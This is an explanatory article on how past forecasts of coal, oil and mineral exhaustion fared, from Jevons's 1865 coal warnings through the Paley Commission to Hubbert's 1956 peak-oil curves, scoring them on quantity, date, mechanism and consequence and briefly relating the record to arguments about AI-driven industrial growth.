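# The track record of resource exhaustion forecasts, from Limits to Growth to peak oil

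## What it means for a resource to run out, and how to score a forecast of it

A resource exhaustion forecast estimates when a fuel or mineral will run short, usually with a warning about what the shortage will do to the economy. Economists, geologists and modellers have published such forecasts since 1865, first for coal and later for oil, copper, phosphorus and many other materials. In *Methods of forecasting future oil supply*, a review for the UK Energy Research Centre, Brandt (2009) judged that oil forecasts had generally turned out wrong, some of them spectacularly, but did not conclude that the next one would be wrong too.

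These forecasts also bear on an argument about artificial intelligence (AI). Some people who study AI expect an "industrial explosion", meaning very fast growth of physical output once AI and robots can build more factories and robots without human labour. Such growth would need enormous amounts of metal and energy, and might run short of them. But people have announced shortages for 160 years, and most of those shortages failed to arrive. Whether this record shows that material limits would not stop an expansion driven by AI depends on why the forecasts failed. Underestimating the amount of copper in the ground is a different mistake from getting the amount right and overlooking a substitute, and the two mistakes have different implications for an economy that grows much faster than any has so far.

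### Reserves, resources and the total that will ever come out

The US Geological Survey, which compiles yearly tables of the world's minerals, defines a resource as any natural concentration of a material that someone could profitably extract now or might be able to extract later, including deposits that geologists only suspect exist (USGS 2026). Reserves are the part that companies have already identified and could extract at a profit with present technology and at present prices. A higher price or a cheaper drilling method therefore turns some resources into reserves, and a fall in the price can turn them back, even if the deposits themselves haven't changed.

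Oil forecasters use a further quantity, the ultimately recoverable resource, which is everything that will ever come out of a region. Sorrell and Speirs (2009), in *Methods of estimating ultimately recoverable resources*, divide it into past output, present reserves and future additions, which come from new discoveries and from upward revisions of old fields. Past output is largely a matter of record, and the rest is partly guesswork. When they wrote, estimates for the world's conventional oil ran from 2,000 to 4,300 billion barrels, and the estimates had drifted upwards for 50 years. (By their definition conventional oil means crude oil and the liquids that come with natural gas, without oil sands, shale oil or extra-heavy oil.)

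The USGS calls reserves a working inventory. A mining company has to pay for drilling and testing before it can report reserves, and it gains little from proving ore that it will not sell for 50 years. *Imperfect Measures*, a draft chapter of about 2001 from the International Institute for Environment and Development, reports that companies in many mineral industries lose interest in proving more once their reserves cover 20 to 30 years of current output. One would therefore expect a healthy industry to have reserves that would last 30 years.

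Copper shows how much companies can add to reserves. In 1970 world reserves were about 280 million tonnes. Mines have since produced about 712 million tonnes, and reserves in 2024 were 980 million tonnes, so companies must have added some 1,400 million tonnes. Geologists in 1970 also estimated total copper resources, discovered and undiscovered, at 1.6 billion tonnes. That estimate was too low, because output since then plus present reserves already comes to 1.69 billion tonnes.

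The same thing happens within individual oil fields. *Sustainable Growth and Valuation of Mineral Reserves* (Adelman 1994) gives the example of Kern River in California, a field discovered in 1899. In 1942 its remaining reserves were 54 million barrels. Over the next 44 years it produced 736 million barrels, and in 1986 it still had 970 million left. Adelman, an MIT economist, attributed the growth to knowledge that companies had gained by investing. He admitted that Kern River is an extreme case, but the pattern held across the United States. Of the 19 billion barrels that companies added to reserves between 1966 and 1977, 17 billion were in fields discovered before 1966. His figures for the Persian Gulf are more dramatic but less reliable, because he said the Gulf states estimated their reserves more generously than American companies would have.

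Firms have refilled their reserves in the past, but they may not always do so. According to Adelman, they renew reserves if, and only if, they expect the investment to be profitable. The history of copper shows that this investment was profitable for half a century.

### Two ways of turning reserves into years

The simplest calculation divides reserves by output. If R is the reserves and C is one year's output, the static index is

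s = R/C

and it gives the number of years the reserves would last if output never changed and nobody added to them. The ratio has a long history, and popular accounts have used it to reassure more often than to alarm. Brandt quotes Tony Hayward, then head of the oil company BP, who in June 2008 cited more than 40 years of proven reserves as a sign that the world had plenty. Brandt considers the ratio nearly useless for predicting supply, because reserves grow and because output does not stay level for decades and then drop to zero in a single year. The copper figures in the IIED chapter bear him out. In 1999 reserves were 340 million tonnes and mines were producing 12.1 million tonnes a year, which gives a static index of 28 years and an empty world in 2027. By 2024 reserves had nearly tripled.

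Output usually grows, and growth shortens the life of any fixed amount. Suppose that it grows continuously at a rate r, so that t years from now it is C·e^(rt). The total that miners extract over the next y years is the area under that curve:

∫₀^y C·e^(rt) dt = (C/r)·(e^(ry) − 1)

The reserves are gone when this total equals R. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives e^(ry) = rs + 1, and taking logarithms gives the exponential index:

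y = ln(rs + 1)/r

The formula became well known through *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which used it to estimate how many years each of the main minerals would last. A team at MIT wrote the book for the Club of Rome, an international group of officials, businessmen and academics.

A hypothetical metal with reserves of 400 million tonnes and output of 10 million tonnes a year illustrates the difference between the two indices. At constant output, the reserves last 40 years. If output grows at 3% a year, they last ln(1 + 0.03 × 40)/0.03, or about 26 years. With five times the reserves, the metal lasts 200 years at constant output but only about 65 years with 3% growth.

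| Reserves | Years at 0% growth | Years at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million tonnes | 40 | 26 |
| 2,000 million tonnes | 200 | 65 |

Five times the metal lasts only two and a half times as long, because by the end of the 65 years the mines are producing seven times as much annually as at the start. Output growing at a rate r doubles every 0.693/r years, or every 23 years at 3% growth. Doubling reserves of any size adds at most one doubling time to the index.

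The serious part of the case for material limits is that, under steady exponential growth, even a very large error in the size of the stock moves the exhaustion date by less than one would think. The weakness is in the formula's inputs. The stock, R, is usually a reserve figure, which is an inventory, and the growth rate, r, has to stay constant for decades while the material becomes scarcer and presumably more expensive.

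### Using it up, pricing it out, or failing to keep pace

People who say a material will run out may mean that the stock will be used up, that extraction will become too costly, or that output cannot rise fast enough.

Using up the whole stock is the most literal meaning of running out and, at past rates of growth, the most remote. The IIED chapter includes an estimate that the earth's crust holds 1.5 quadrillion tonnes of copper, counting all depths and concentrations, which is 124 million years of output at the rate of the late 1990s. On the exponential index, the same copper would last 736 years with growth of 2% a year and 313 years with growth of 5%. These are unrealistic upper limits, since nobody would mine the whole crust. They also leave out recycling. Used copper still exists, although recovering it may be expensive, whereas burnt oil is gone and has to be replaced with another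 source of energy.

Cost would end the mining long before the mineral physically ran out. Adelman argued that no mineral will ever literally be exhausted. When the next tonne costs more to extract than buyers will pay, the industry shrinks and leaves the rest in the ground. Companies tend to work the better deposits first, so costs ought to rise, but better knowledge of where to look and how to extract has held them down. Adelman called this an endless tug-of-war, which mankind had "so far" won.

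Anyone who thinks of scarcity this way will look at costs and prices before tonnages. *Mineral Depletion, with Special Reference to Petroleum* (Adelman, 1990) reports that the cost of developing new oil reserves had been stable worldwide since 1955, and infers that oil had not become scarcer. The IIED chapter also favours economic measures, with reservations. Prices respond to cartels, strikes and recessions as well as to geology, and the oil price jump of the early 1970s owed more to the market power of OPEC, the exporters' cartel, than to depletion. Ecological economists add that market prices leave out much of the environmental damage from extraction, so a material can look cheap while its full cost is rising.

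Even when the stock of a resource is large, output may not be able to rise fast enough, which is a separate problem. Sorrell and Speirs repeat a saying from the oil debate that the size of the tap matters, not the size of the tank. The world has several times more non-conventional oil, such as oil sands, than conventional oil. But non-conventional oil is costly and difficult to extract, and if it can only be produced slowly, it may not make up for declining output elsewhere. Reserve tables do not show this kind of limit. It is especially important in arguments about very fast growth, because the faster demand grows, the less time there is to open new mines.

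### Four marks for each forecast

A forecast can be right about one thing and badly wrong about another, so separate marks for quantity, date, mechanism and consequence are more useful than a single verdict of "failed" or "vindicated".

Scoring a forecast on quantity means checking whether the forecaster had the recoverable amount right. An estimate was too low if past output plus present reserves exceed it, as they do for the copper resources estimated in 1970, but nobody can confirm an estimate of the ultimately recoverable resource until extraction has stopped for good.

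To score the date, we check whether the peak or shortage came when the forecaster said it would. Demanding the exact year would be harsh, since Brandt thinks that simple models cannot predict it, although they can probably indicate the decade of a peak if the estimate of recoverable oil is sound. The date is also less sensitive to the amount of recoverable oil than the heated debate suggests. According to Sorrell and Speirs, an extra billion barrels in the ground delays the peak by 4.7 days in a simple model of world oil output.

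Mechanism is about whether the event happened for the reason the forecast gave, so a forecast that was right by luck loses marks. The invented metal was forecast to run out in 26 years. If the true stock were five times larger and output grew by 12.5% a year instead of 3%, it would still run out in 26 years, and the forecaster would have the right date despite two large errors. Output can also fall when nothing is scarce. Adelman pointed out that the output of long-playing records rose and fell between 1948 and 1990 along much the same curve that people draw for oil. Record output fell because buyers had moved to something else, not because a fixed stock was running out.

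That example also bears on consequence, meaning whether the predicted harm followed. A peak in a material's output is harmful if people still want the material and have no alternative. If a cheaper substitute caused the peak, the forecaster may get full marks for the date but none for predicting that famine or industrial collapse would follow.

### Forecasts, scenarios and the choice of evidence

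Some of the best-known warnings were conditional scenarios rather than forecasts in the ordinary sense. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, such as "The metal will be gone in 26 years." A conditional scenario is a claim about what would happen if certain conditions held, and its author may hope to prevent that outcome. An example is "If output grows by 3% a year and nobody adds to the reserves, the metal will be gone in 26 years." This is arithmetic, and it remains true even if slower growth or new reserves make the metal last much longer.

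The MIT team insisted on this distinction. It called its computer runs predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word" and compared them to predictions about a ball thrown straight up. The ball will certainly rise, slow down and fall, but predicting when and where it will land takes far more exact information. The team also warned in the Club of Rome book that neither index can capture what will determine the supply of a mineral. Many readers ignored the warning. OilfieldWiki's *The Limits to Growth* recounts that environmental groups calling for restrictions and sceptics mocking the result both treated the exponential index as the number of years until the world ran out.

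The first step in scoring a scenario is to check whether its conditions held. If they did not, the outcome can neither refute nor confirm it. Authors who disclaim exact dates should also get no credit when a date happens to fit. The disclaimer is only a partial defence, though, because publishing a scenario in which present behaviour continues invites readers to think it likely, and it is fair to ask whether it was. Some claims fall between a scenario and a forecast. The Limits to Growth (1972) states that, if demand keeps growing exponentially, the great majority of important nonrenewable resources will be extremely costly in 100 years, whatever one assumes about discoveries, technology or recycling. That amounts to a forecast for 2072 with one condition.

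The choice of which forecasts to score can decide the result. People enjoy retelling failed forecasts of ruin and forget modest ones that came true. US oil output peaked in 1970, and the geologist M. King Hubbert is famous for predicting this in 1956, but Brandt found earlier forecasts that are little known. An analyst named Ayres wrote in 1953 that the peak would come in 1960 or 1970, depending on how much oil the country had. One month before Hubbert's forecast, analysts at Chase Manhattan Bank published a curve that peaked in 1970. A list of notorious failures would omit both of these forecasts. Listing only successes would also distort the result, because it would leave out misses such as a presidential commission's 1952 forecast of a peak between 1963 and 1967.

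A forecast's score also depends on the year in which one checks it. In 1985 an economic paper valued the US government's minerals, mostly oil, by taking 1981 prices and assuming that they would rise by 3% a year after inflation. Adelman noted that by 1993 the real price of oil had fallen by about 70%. A 1970 prediction that oil would become more expensive would have looked accurate in 1981 and much less so in 1993. The fairest year to check a forecast is the one that the forecaster named. If the forecaster named no year, or the trend has since reversed, the whole path of prices or output is better evidence than any single point on it. Forecasts of a peak take longer to check, because nobody can recognise a peak until output has been falling for years, and even then output may recover.

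## Forecasts of coal and oil exhaustion, 1865 to 1952

### Jevons on British coal

In the 1860s Britain used more coal than all other countries combined, and its lead in manufacturing depended on cheap fuel. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that rising coal prices must check the country's growth within a century, or by the 1960s.

Reliable figures for British coal output went back only to 1854. Output grew by an average of 3.26% a year over the next nine years, and by 3.7% a year between the boom years of 1854 and 1861. Jevons settled on 3.5% and projected growth from 83.6 million tons in 1861. He called this consumption, but his figures covered all coal mined, including exports. At that rate, annual output would reach 331 million tons in 1901 and 2,607 million in 1961, and the total over 110 years would be about 100 billion tons. The geologist Edward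 Hull had estimated that Britain had 83 billion tons within 4,000 feet of the surface.

Hull's coal would have lasted almost 1,000 years on the static index but only about 103 on the exponential index. Jevons understood the difference, and complained that writers who divided the coal in the ground by one year's output had not estimated its duration at all. He also saw that the exact stock hardly mattered. He thought 50% more coal would delay the climax of Britain's growth by perhaps a generation. The exponential formula gives a delay of only 12 years.

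Jevons called the coal mines "literally inexhaustible" because nobody could afford to get to the bottom of them. Miners would have to go deeper, and deep mining was expensive and risky. One shaft, at Monkwearmouth, took twenty years to complete, and the owners had to pay for it long before they could sell the coal. Jevons reckoned that manufacturers would pay twice as much for fuel if the average depth reached 2,000 feet, and even more at 4,000 feet, though he couldn't say how much.

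Jevons expected Britain to suffer from paying more for coal than its competitors did. He thought the iron industry would leave first, for Pennsylvania, where coal was plentiful and easy to reach. After that, the British would either become poor or see their young people emigrate every year.

Jevons did not think that more efficient engines would make coal last longer. Scottish ironmasters had cut the coal they used per ton of iron by more than two thirds, but their total consumption had then risen tenfold because people found so many new uses for the cheaper iron. Economists now call this the Jevons paradox.

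Jevons also did not believe that anything else could replace coal. Windmills stood idle in calm weather, and a single large ironworks would have needed 1,000 of them. Water power tied factories to rivers. Britain would have needed forests two and a half times its own size to replace coal with timber. Electricity was only a way of carrying power, and steam engines were the cheapest way to generate it. Hydrogen took up too much room and leaked. Jevons admitted that petroleum was better than coal for many purposes, but it cost about £15 a ton, and he believed that it came from coal and that the natural supply was small. Even if somebody discovered a wholly new source of power, he saw no reason to think that Britain would have an unusually large share of it.

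Much of this was a fair account of the machines of 1865, but Jevons mistakenly expected only steam engines to improve. He thought they would become two or three times as efficient, and that windmills and water wheels were already close to their limits. He also wrote that air travel would never be commercially viable.

The table compares the extrapolation with actual output, in millions of tons. The output figures come from *Coal Production for United Kingdom*, a series in FRED, the online database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which covers each year up to 1921. The 1913 figure in the middle column is Jevons's 1911 figure with two more years of growth at 3.5%.

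| Year | At 3.5% growth | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 118 | 117 |
| 1881 | 166 | 154 |
| 1891 | 235 | 186 |
| 1901 | 331 | 219 |
| 1911 | 467 | 272 |
| 1913 | 500 | 287 |

The two columns agree almost exactly for ten years and then diverge. Output reached its all-time peak in 1913, at 57% of the extrapolated figure.

Jevons extrapolated the growth to show that it had to stop, and he wrote that Britain could never reach the higher figures in his table. He therefore expected the gap between the columns. Two royal commissions called the table a failed prediction, but A. W. Flux, the economist who edited the 1906 edition of Jevons's book, protested that they had misread it. Flux noted that growth had already slowed to about 2% a year and that Britain had fallen to second place among coal producers in 1899. He added that the slowdown might be harmless, since coal use had grown unusually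 fast while industry was converting to steam.

A shortage of coal may not have caused the stop. The yearly figures add up to about 9.2 billion tons from 1861 to 1913, so miners had extracted only a ninth of Hull's 83 billion tons when output peaked. Even if they had matched the record output of 1913 in every year since, the total would now be about 41 billion tons, or half of Hull's estimate. *Solid Fuels and Derived Gases* (2026), the official coal statistics from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, puts the mines' output in 2025 at just 120,000 tonnes, and coal met 0.8% of the country's energy demand. The last coal-fired power station had closed in September 2024. Officials that year still counted 3.8 billion tonnes of coal in Great Britain as economically recoverable, which would last about 32,000 years on the static index.

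Jevons therefore did poorly on quantity, and his error was unusual because Hull's estimate, which he adopted, was far above what anyone has wanted to extract. He did well on the date, since growth slowed within twenty years and output peaked within fifty, although a window of a century made success easier.

Jevons was half right about the mechanism. American coal output overtook Britain's, and Germany's grew quickly, much as he had warned. But the later decline of British coal came largely from the substitutes he had dismissed, above all oil and gas. As early as 1906, Flux reported that waterfalls in some other countries generated electricity more cheaply than British coal did. Jevons had also ruled out importing coal on a large scale, yet Britain's net imports peaked at around 50 million tonnes in 2006. Britain did lose the industrial supremacy it had built on coal, but it did not sink into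 poverty, and North Sea oil and gas made it a net exporter of energy in the 1980s and 1990s.

### American warnings about oil

Americans began to worry about running out of oil soon after they began to drill for it. In the industry's early days, the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie and a partner dug a pool to hold 100,000 barrels, planning to sell the oil at ten dollars a barrel once the wells ran dry. They lost thousands of barrels while they waited, and gave up. Crawford tells this story and many others in *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw*. He argues that such fears are mistaken, so his examples aren't a fair sample of past predictions, but they do include statements by people who were in a position to know.

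In 1885 the state geologist of Pennsylvania, then the centre of the industry, called oil "a temporary and vanishing phenomenon" and said young men would live to see its end. In 1909 the US Geological Survey published its first assessment of the country's oil. The Survey forecast that if output kept growing at the current rate, it would begin to fall markedly within a few years and reach zero in about 1935. It repeated this forecast in its annual reports for almost twenty years.

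David White, the Survey's chief geologist, wrote in 1919 that US oil output would soon pass its peak, possibly within three years. He added that many well-informed geologists and engineers expected the peak by 1921, and that some of the evidence pointed to a date before 1920. In 1921 Victor Anderson, president of the Colorado School of Mines, said that the average middle-aged man would live to see the virtual exhaustion of the world's oil wells. Newspapers in the 1920s carried more than a thousand articles predicting an oil famine or something like it.

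US oil output was about 22 million barrels in 1885, 183 million in 1909 and 378 million in 1919. It rose to about 472 million in 1921, the year it was forecast to peak. It reached 1 billion by 1929 and was again about 1 billion in 1935, when the Survey had expected none. In 2024 it was 4.8 billion, the highest ever.

The Pennsylvania geologist was nearly right about his own state, where output peaked in 1891, but he mistakenly treated Pennsylvania as the whole industry. White's contemporaries knew about Texas and California, but not about the large fields that companies found in Oklahoma and Texas in the 1920s and 1930s, or the still larger ones in the Middle East. Known fields, such as Kern River, also held more oil than their owners had thought.

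Drilling and exploration methods also improved. Drillers had traditionally broken rock by repeatedly dropping a heavy chisel on it. Rotary drills, which grind through rock with a turning bit, replaced this method and made deeper wells practical. From the 1920s, geophysicists located rock structures likely to hold oil by setting off explosions and timing the echoes, so companies no longer had to rely on what they could see at the surface.

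The oilman J. S. Cullinan warned in 1918 that all the oil within reach of known drilling methods would be gone within the lifetime of his readers' children unless the industry radically changed those methods at once. The industry did change them, so the later growth in output does not refute his forecast. White set no such condition. He expected output to peak within about three years, but it rose for most of the next fifty.

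The warnings that gave a date or a national total did badly on all four points. The quantity was much too low. The date was wrong by half a century even if one counts the US peak of 1970, which output has since passed. Buyers in the 1920s did not go short, so neither the predicted mechanism nor its consequence occurred. Believing the warnings also caused some harm. The German industrialist Carl Bosch spent enormous sums of his company's money on making petrol from coal, which was expensive and made sense only if oil was about to become scarce.

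### The Paley Commission's projections to 1975

Prices of raw materials jumped when the Korean War began, and in January 1951 President Truman appointed a commission under William Paley to study America's long-term supply. Its report, *Resources for Freedom*, published in June 1952, was far more careful than the oil warnings. The commissioners wrote that the country was running out of "the evident, the cheap, the accessible" and would have to pay more for the rest. Like Jevons, they did not expect any material to run out completely.

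Most of the commission's numbers were projections of demand. It first estimated the number of workers in 1975, their weekly hours and their output per hour, which together implied that the economy would double between 1950 and 1975. It then divided this larger economy into the main kinds of spending, such as construction and machinery, and worked out how much of each material they would require, allowing for substitutions already under way. It assumed that the relative prices of materials would stay at their 1950 levels, so the projections show how much Americans would want at those prices, whether or not anyone could supply it.

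Cooper (1975), in *Resource Needs Revisited*, compared these projections with US consumption in 1972. He thought 1972 was a fairer test than 1975, which was a recession year, and the commission had said that "1975" meant some time in the 1970s. The table shows eight of his 24 minerals. The last column shows how far projected consumption was above or below actual consumption.

| Material | Projected growth, 1950–75 | Actual growth, 1950–72 | Error in level |
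|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | 1,845% | 473% | +239% |
| Cobalt | 344% | 71% | +160% |
| Tin | 18% | −25% | +57% |
| Coal | 54% | 6% | +45% |
| Copper | 43% | 31% | +9% |
| Aluminium | 291% | 382% | −19% |
| Natural gas | 142% | 282% | −37% |
| Platinum | 30% | 215% | −59% |

Half of the 24 projections were within 20% of actual consumption, which is respectable over such a period, but the average error was 46% and 17 of the projections were too high. The economy grew faster than the commission had expected. Spending on machinery and other producers' equipment grew almost three times as much as projected. The commissioners had trouble imagining that Americans would pay for more than 75 million telephones in 1975, but the country had 116 million by 1972. This growth should have pushed metal use above the projections, but the country needed less of most metals than projected.

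One possible explanation is that the metals did become scarce, their prices rose, and buyers used less. Cooper found only modest support for it. Copper more than doubled in price while prices in general rose by 46%, and copper consumption fell below the projection. But magnesium's relative price rose only modestly, and its consumption missed the projection by a factor of three. Natural gas rose steeply in price, yet Americans used far more of it than projected. Price changes fit the explanation for 13 of the 24 minerals, which is close to what chance would produce.

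Recycling did not explain the gap either. The commission had projected scrap recovery for six metals, and industry recovered less of each than projected. A rough calculation suggests that metal in imported goods did not explain the gap, since American exports contained about as much. Cooper concluded that the commission erred by ignoring technical change beyond what engineers already knew in 1950. Manufacturers learned to make more with less material, some perhaps because they feared a shortage.

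The commission also made rougher projections for the non-communist world as a whole. These mostly erred in the opposite direction from its projections for the United States, and were too low for 11 of the 15 products covered. The world economy had grown at an unprecedented rate, and Cooper suggested that the resulting demand might have raised the prices of many minerals and so led Americans to economise.

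Landsberg, in *Resources for Freedom in Retrospect*, judged the commission more kindly 35 years after its report. He worked at Resources for the Future, a research organisation that owed its existence to the report, so he was likely to be sympathetic. He preferred to judge each projection by its direction, and the commission had done well by that measure, correctly expecting slow growth for copper, lead and zinc and fast growth for aluminium and fertilisers. He also measured to 1975, not 1972, and the recession brought the economy closer to the projection.

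Landsberg also showed that an accurate forecast can come from poor reasoning. The commission assumed that energy use would grow as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, and it grew at 3.1%. The commissioners had stressed how much more efficiently people could use energy, but they left efficiency out of their calculation. The total was also close despite large errors in its parts. Railways switched from steam to diesel and households from coal to oil and gas, which kept coal consumption well below the projection. Resources for the Future's *Projections in Retrospect* lists this habit of relying on a steady relationship between two totals when their components are diverging as one of several forecasting problems.

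The commission deserves a middling mark for its quantity forecasts, most of which projected how much Americans would use. It predicted that US oil output would peak three to seven years earlier than it did. It was right that scarcity shows up as higher costs, and about half of the minerals rose in price faster than goods in general. But it gave too little weight to inventions that let manufacturers use less. Its prediction of higher costs rather than a collapse was the most accurate forecast of consequences made between 1865 and 1952. The commission did not foresee the 1973 oil shock, and the index of its report has no entry for the Middle East.

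## Hubbert's production curve and his 1956 forecasts

In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) asked how much oil the ground could still supply and when output would have to fall, whereas the Paley Commission had mostly asked how much fuel and metal Americans would want. Hubbert, the chief geology consultant at Shell's research laboratory in Houston, read the paper to a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute in San Antonio that March. His forecast for US oil became famous when output peaked in 1970, but his forecasts for world oil and US natural gas, made in the same paper with the same method, turned out badly.

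### Estimating a total and drawing a curve

US oil output grew by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. By the end of 1955 the country had produced about 53 billion barrels, half of them in the previous 16 years. Hubbert pointed out that such growth soon leads to absurd levels of output. Ten doublings from the 1903 level of 100 million barrels a year would bring output to 100 billion.

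Hubbert used two facts to work out when the growth would end. Output of a fixed resource starts at zero and must return to zero once the resource is gone. On a graph of annual output against time, the area under the curve up to any date is the total amount extracted by then, so the area under the whole curve is the ultimately recoverable resource, which forecasters write as U.

Hubbert first estimated U. He began with an estimate by L. G. Weeks of Standard Oil of New Jersey, who put the figure for the land area of the United States at 110 billion barrels. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion because companies had since become better at recovering oil, then added 20 billion for offshore fields, for a total of 150 billion. The total included only crude oil, not oil shale or tar sands.

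The second step is to draw a curve with that area. Each rectangle on Hubbert's graph paper stood for 25 billion barrels, so the curve could cover six rectangles. Past output already filled a little over two, which left just under four for the rest of the rise, the peak and a decline that would be long because old fields empty slowly.

The last step is to read the date of the peak off the curve. With a total of 150 billion barrels, Hubbert found it almost impossible to draw a curve that did not peak at about 1965. He then supposed that this total was 50 billion barrels too low, the equivalent of eight East Texas oil fields, and drew a second curve for 200 billion, which peaked at about 1970.

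The two facts do not require a single peak, and Hubbert wrote that output could have several. He gave the example of Illinois, where output peaked soon after 1905 and again, much higher, in 1940, after geologists had begun to explore with seismographs. He used the area under the curve to predict a third cycle there, because he estimated the state's total at about 4 billion barrels and companies had extracted less than half of it.

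### The logistic version

Hubbert drew the curves of 1956 by hand and gave no equation for them. Brandt (2006), in *Testing Hubbert*, traces the equation to a paper of 1959, in which Hubbert adopted the logistic curve for cumulative output:

Q(t) = U/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here Q(t) is all the oil extracted up to time t, k is the growth rate in the early years, and t₀ is a date that the analyst has to find. Long before t₀, Q grows at nearly the rate k. Long after it, Q levels off just below U. Annual output, P, is the rate at which Q changes, and differentiating gives

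P = dQ/dt = kQ(1 − Q/U)

The term kQ is ordinary compound growth, and the term in brackets is the share of the oil still in the ground, which slows the growth as it shrinks. Plotted against Q, output is a parabola that equals zero when Q = 0 and again when Q = U. A parabola is highest midway between its zeros, so output peaks when Q = U/2, and its height there is

P = k × (U/2) × (1/2) = kU/4

The first equation gives Q = U/2 when t = t₀, so t₀ is the year of the peak.

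Hubbert's own figures provide an example. At the start of 1956 cumulative output was 52.5 billion barrels, and output in 1955 had been 2.42 billion. If U is 150 billion, 65% of the oil is left, and the equation for P gives k = 2.42/(52.5 × 0.65), or about 7.1% a year. Rearranging the first equation gives the time until the peak:

t₀ − t = ln(U/Q − 1)/k

This comes to ln(1.857)/0.071, or 8.7 years, which puts the peak in late 1964. Repeating the calculation with U a third larger gives the second row of the table.

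| U (billion barrels) | k | Year of peak | Output at peak (billion barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 7.1% | 1964 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 6.3% | 1972 | 3.1 |

The extra 50 billion barrels would have lasted 20 years at the 1955 rate of output, but they delay the peak by only eight years, or five in Hubbert's drawing, because output climbs higher before it falls and much of the extra oil comes out during the decline. Jevons noticed the same insensitivity in coal.

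The equation also offers a way to estimate U without asking a geologist. Dividing both sides of the equation for P by Q gives

P/Q = k − (k/U) × Q

If output follows a logistic curve, a graph of P/Q against Q is a straight line. It starts at k on the vertical axis and reaches the horizontal axis at U. In the example with 200 billion barrels, annual output is 4.6% of cumulative output when Q is 52.5 billion, 3.1% when Q is 100 billion and 1.6% when Q is 150 billion. An analyst with only those three points could extend a line through them to zero at 200 billion. *Global Oil Production* (Bentley and Boyle, 2008), a review sympathetic to Hubbert, credits this technique to a paper he published in 1982.

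Quite different values of U can fit real production data almost equally well. Sorrell and Speirs cite a logistic fit to US output up to 1988 in which the measure of fit moved only from 0.988 to 0.991, where 1 is a perfect fit, as U varied from 160 to 250 billion barrels. In another case they cite, two different curves fitted the US record equally well, but one implied a total of 235 billion barrels and the other 445 billion. The choice between similar bell shapes makes less difference. Bartlett (2000), in *An Analysis of U.S. and World Oil Production Patterns Using Hubbert-Style Curves*, found no clear reason in the data to prefer the logistic bell curve to the Gaussian one.

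### The American oil forecast

*M. King Hubbert's Lower 48 Prediction Revisited* (Resilience, 2006) quotes the advance copy of Hubbert's talk, in which he expected US output to peak within 10 or 15 years, between 1966 and 1971. It peaked in 1970. That date matches his curve for 200 billion barrels, which he had offered as a check on his main estimate, though the main estimate was only five years out. The curve peaked at 3 billion barrels a year, according to Brian Towler in the Oil & Gas Journal, while actual output in 1970 was 3.5 billion.

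Output then fell for 38 years, to a low of 1.8 billion barrels in 2008, according to *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023). The decline was slower than Hubbert had forecast, and in 2000 the country produced about 2.3 times as much oil as his lower curve indicated. After 2008 tight oil reversed the decline, and in 2018 output passed the 1970 peak. Deming calculates that by 2019 output was more than 13 times the level on the lower curve and more than six times the level on the higher one. In 2024 it was 4.8 billion barrels.

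The estimate of U also looked better in 2000 than it does now. Past output plus reserves came to 196.5 billion barrels in 2000, so Hubbert's higher figure seemed almost exactly right. By the end of 2021, companies had extracted 239 billion barrels. Richard Gonzalez, an oil economist, had objected in 1957 that totals of 150 to 200 billion would prove too low because of better techniques and new discoveries, and he cited an Interior Department figure of 300 billion. Gonzalez was right that those totals were too low, but anyone who relied on his argument alone would have had no warning of a decline in output that lasted almost four decades.

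Hubbert's geological explanation for the decline in output held up well, at least until 2008. Oil prices quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, and companies drilled far more wells, yet output did not return to its peak. Bentley and Boyle report Hubbert's later observation that discoveries had fallen from about 200 barrels per foot drilled to only eight by about 1980. Regulation also affected the curve. Between 1957 and 1968, Texas regulators ordered producers to leave more than half of the state's capacity idle, so output before the peak was lower than the fields would have allowed.

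Hubbert did not expect Americans to run short of liquid fuel, because manufacturers could make it from coal or oil shale, but he warned that demand would increasingly exceed what the country's oil fields could supply. Imports filled the gap, rising from 3.2 to 6.2 million barrels a day by 1973. For the longer term, he looked to nuclear power. He assumed that breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they consume, would become standard fairly soon, but they have not.

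### World oil and American gas

Hubbert estimated U for the world at 1,250 billion barrels. He started from Weeks's total of 1,000 billion and raised the Middle East's share from 155 to 375 billion, which he called a rough order of magnitude. He assumed that output would reach about two and a half times its level at the time, or 12.5 billion barrels a year, which put the peak near 2000.

In 1977 the world produced 21.7 billion barrels of oil, 74% more than Hubbert's forecast peak and 23 years before that peak was due. Deming gives 34 billion barrels for 2018, which appears to include some liquids other than crude. Crude production alone was about 30 billion barrels in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration, and has not gone into lasting decline. Hubbert's estimate of total recoverable oil was also much too low, and estimates made in 2009 for conventional oil started at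 2,000 billion barrels.

Hubbert's forecast for US natural gas failed in the same way. He considered deriving the gas total from the oil total, using the ratio of gas to oil in either current output or reserves. One ratio gave 540 trillion cubic feet and the other 860 trillion. He settled on 850 trillion, an estimate by the geologist Wallace Pratt, and drew a curve that peaked at about 14 trillion a year around 1970. Output did peak in the early 1970s, but at about 22 trillion. It then fell, recovered, and reached about 38 trillion in 2024, according to the EIA. Cumulative output now exceeds the 850 trillion he thought the country would ever produce.

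| Forecast of 1956 | U | Peak year | Peak output | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US oil, lower curve | 150 billion barrels | 1965 | not stated | Peak of 3.5 billion in 1970; 4.8 billion in 2024 |
| US oil, higher curve | 200 billion barrels | 1970 | 3 billion | As above |
| World oil | 1,250 billion barrels | about 2000 | 12.5 billion | About 30 billion in 2024 |
| US gas | 850 trillion cubic feet | about 1970 | 14 trillion | About 22 trillion in the early 1970s; 38 trillion in 2024 |

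Hubbert's gas forecast was about right on the date of the peak if we consider only the years up to 2000. But the peak was more than 50% higher than he expected, and the gas came from a larger stock than he thought existed. His errors in the stock and in the rate of extraction offset each other, as with the invented metal in the first section.

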